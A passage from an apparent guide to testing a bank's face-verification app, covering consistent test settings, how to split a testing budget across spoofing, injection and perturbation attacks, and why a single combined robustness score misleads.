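The bank should fix the app's version, the threshold and the number of tries before testing starts, and use the same settings in every row. Otherwise the vendor could pass by using a strict threshold for the attacks and a lenient one for the volunteers, a combination no customer would ever use. The bank should also repeat the affected tests when the vendor replaces the matcher, even if the app looks the same.

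### Spending a limited budget

The bank should first ask who can reach each entry point. Anyone with a stolen document can stand in front of the camera. Injection takes more preparation, but the attacker owns the phone and can modify it or run the app in an emulator. Allgrove notes that online communities, one with 45,000 users, share instructions for this. Perturbations and master faces are harder still, because they require a copy of the matcher or a close substitute.

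The bank has a FIDO level 2 certificate, and its vendor has documented the injection defences, but nobody has attacked them. Suppose the bank estimates the number of attempts a year and the highest success rate that the existing evidence does not rule out.

| Attack | Attempts a year | Highest success rate still possible | Possible successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A similar stranger's own face | 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 |
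| Fake at the sensor | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| Injected recording or deepfake | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Perturbed or wide-matching picture | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The 0.33% figure is ten times the FAR limit, to allow for similarity. Injection should be tested first because it is the largest unknown. If testing shows that at most 5% of injection attacks succeed, injection accounts for at most 100 successes, and the next day of testing is better spent on fakes.

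With 100 working days, the bank might give 35 to injection, 25 to a trial with volunteers, 20 to fakes, 10 to rare conditions and 10 to perturbations and wide-matching inputs together. It can save some of that time by having the same volunteers try the app in bright and dim light, let the testers copy their faces for masks, and supply photos for the computed attacks.

The injection test should begin with a plain recording of the target. If that gets through, an attacker doesn't need a perturbation, and the bank should fix the injection defence before paying anyone to compute one. If the camera check stops every file, the bank should still run a short perturbation test with the check switched off. One skilled attacker could put the method into a program that thousands of others can use, which would make the estimate of 20 attempts a year far too low.

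A phone maker would divide the testing budget differently. If the link from the camera to the matcher is encrypted and authenticated, someone who steals a phone can normally reach only the sensor. Most of the budget should then go to testing with fakes and lookalikes, and to checking that the link is secure.

### Why one robustness score would mislead

A vendor may offer to combine the six results into a single robustness score. The bank should refuse, because the results are percentages of different things. If a perturbation changes the decision for 40% of image pairs and the app rejects 3% of genuine applicants, the average of 21.5% is not a percentage of either image pairs or applicants.

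The average can also improve while the product gets worse. Suppose the vendor raises the threshold, which cuts successful perturbations from 40% to 20% but raises rejections of genuine applicants from 3% to 9%. The average falls from 21.5% to 14.5%. With 20 perturbed pictures and 200,000 genuine applicants a year, the change stops four attacks and rejects another 12,000 genuine applicants.

Weighting each result by how often the situation occurs is better, and the table of possible successes does this for attacks. But attackers change their methods when one stops working, so last year's counts are a poor guide to next year's. Rejected customers need a separate total, because the bank can't add them to stolen accounts without deciding how many rejections are as bad as one theft. A simpler method is to set a pass mark for each row before testing and require the app to meet every one.
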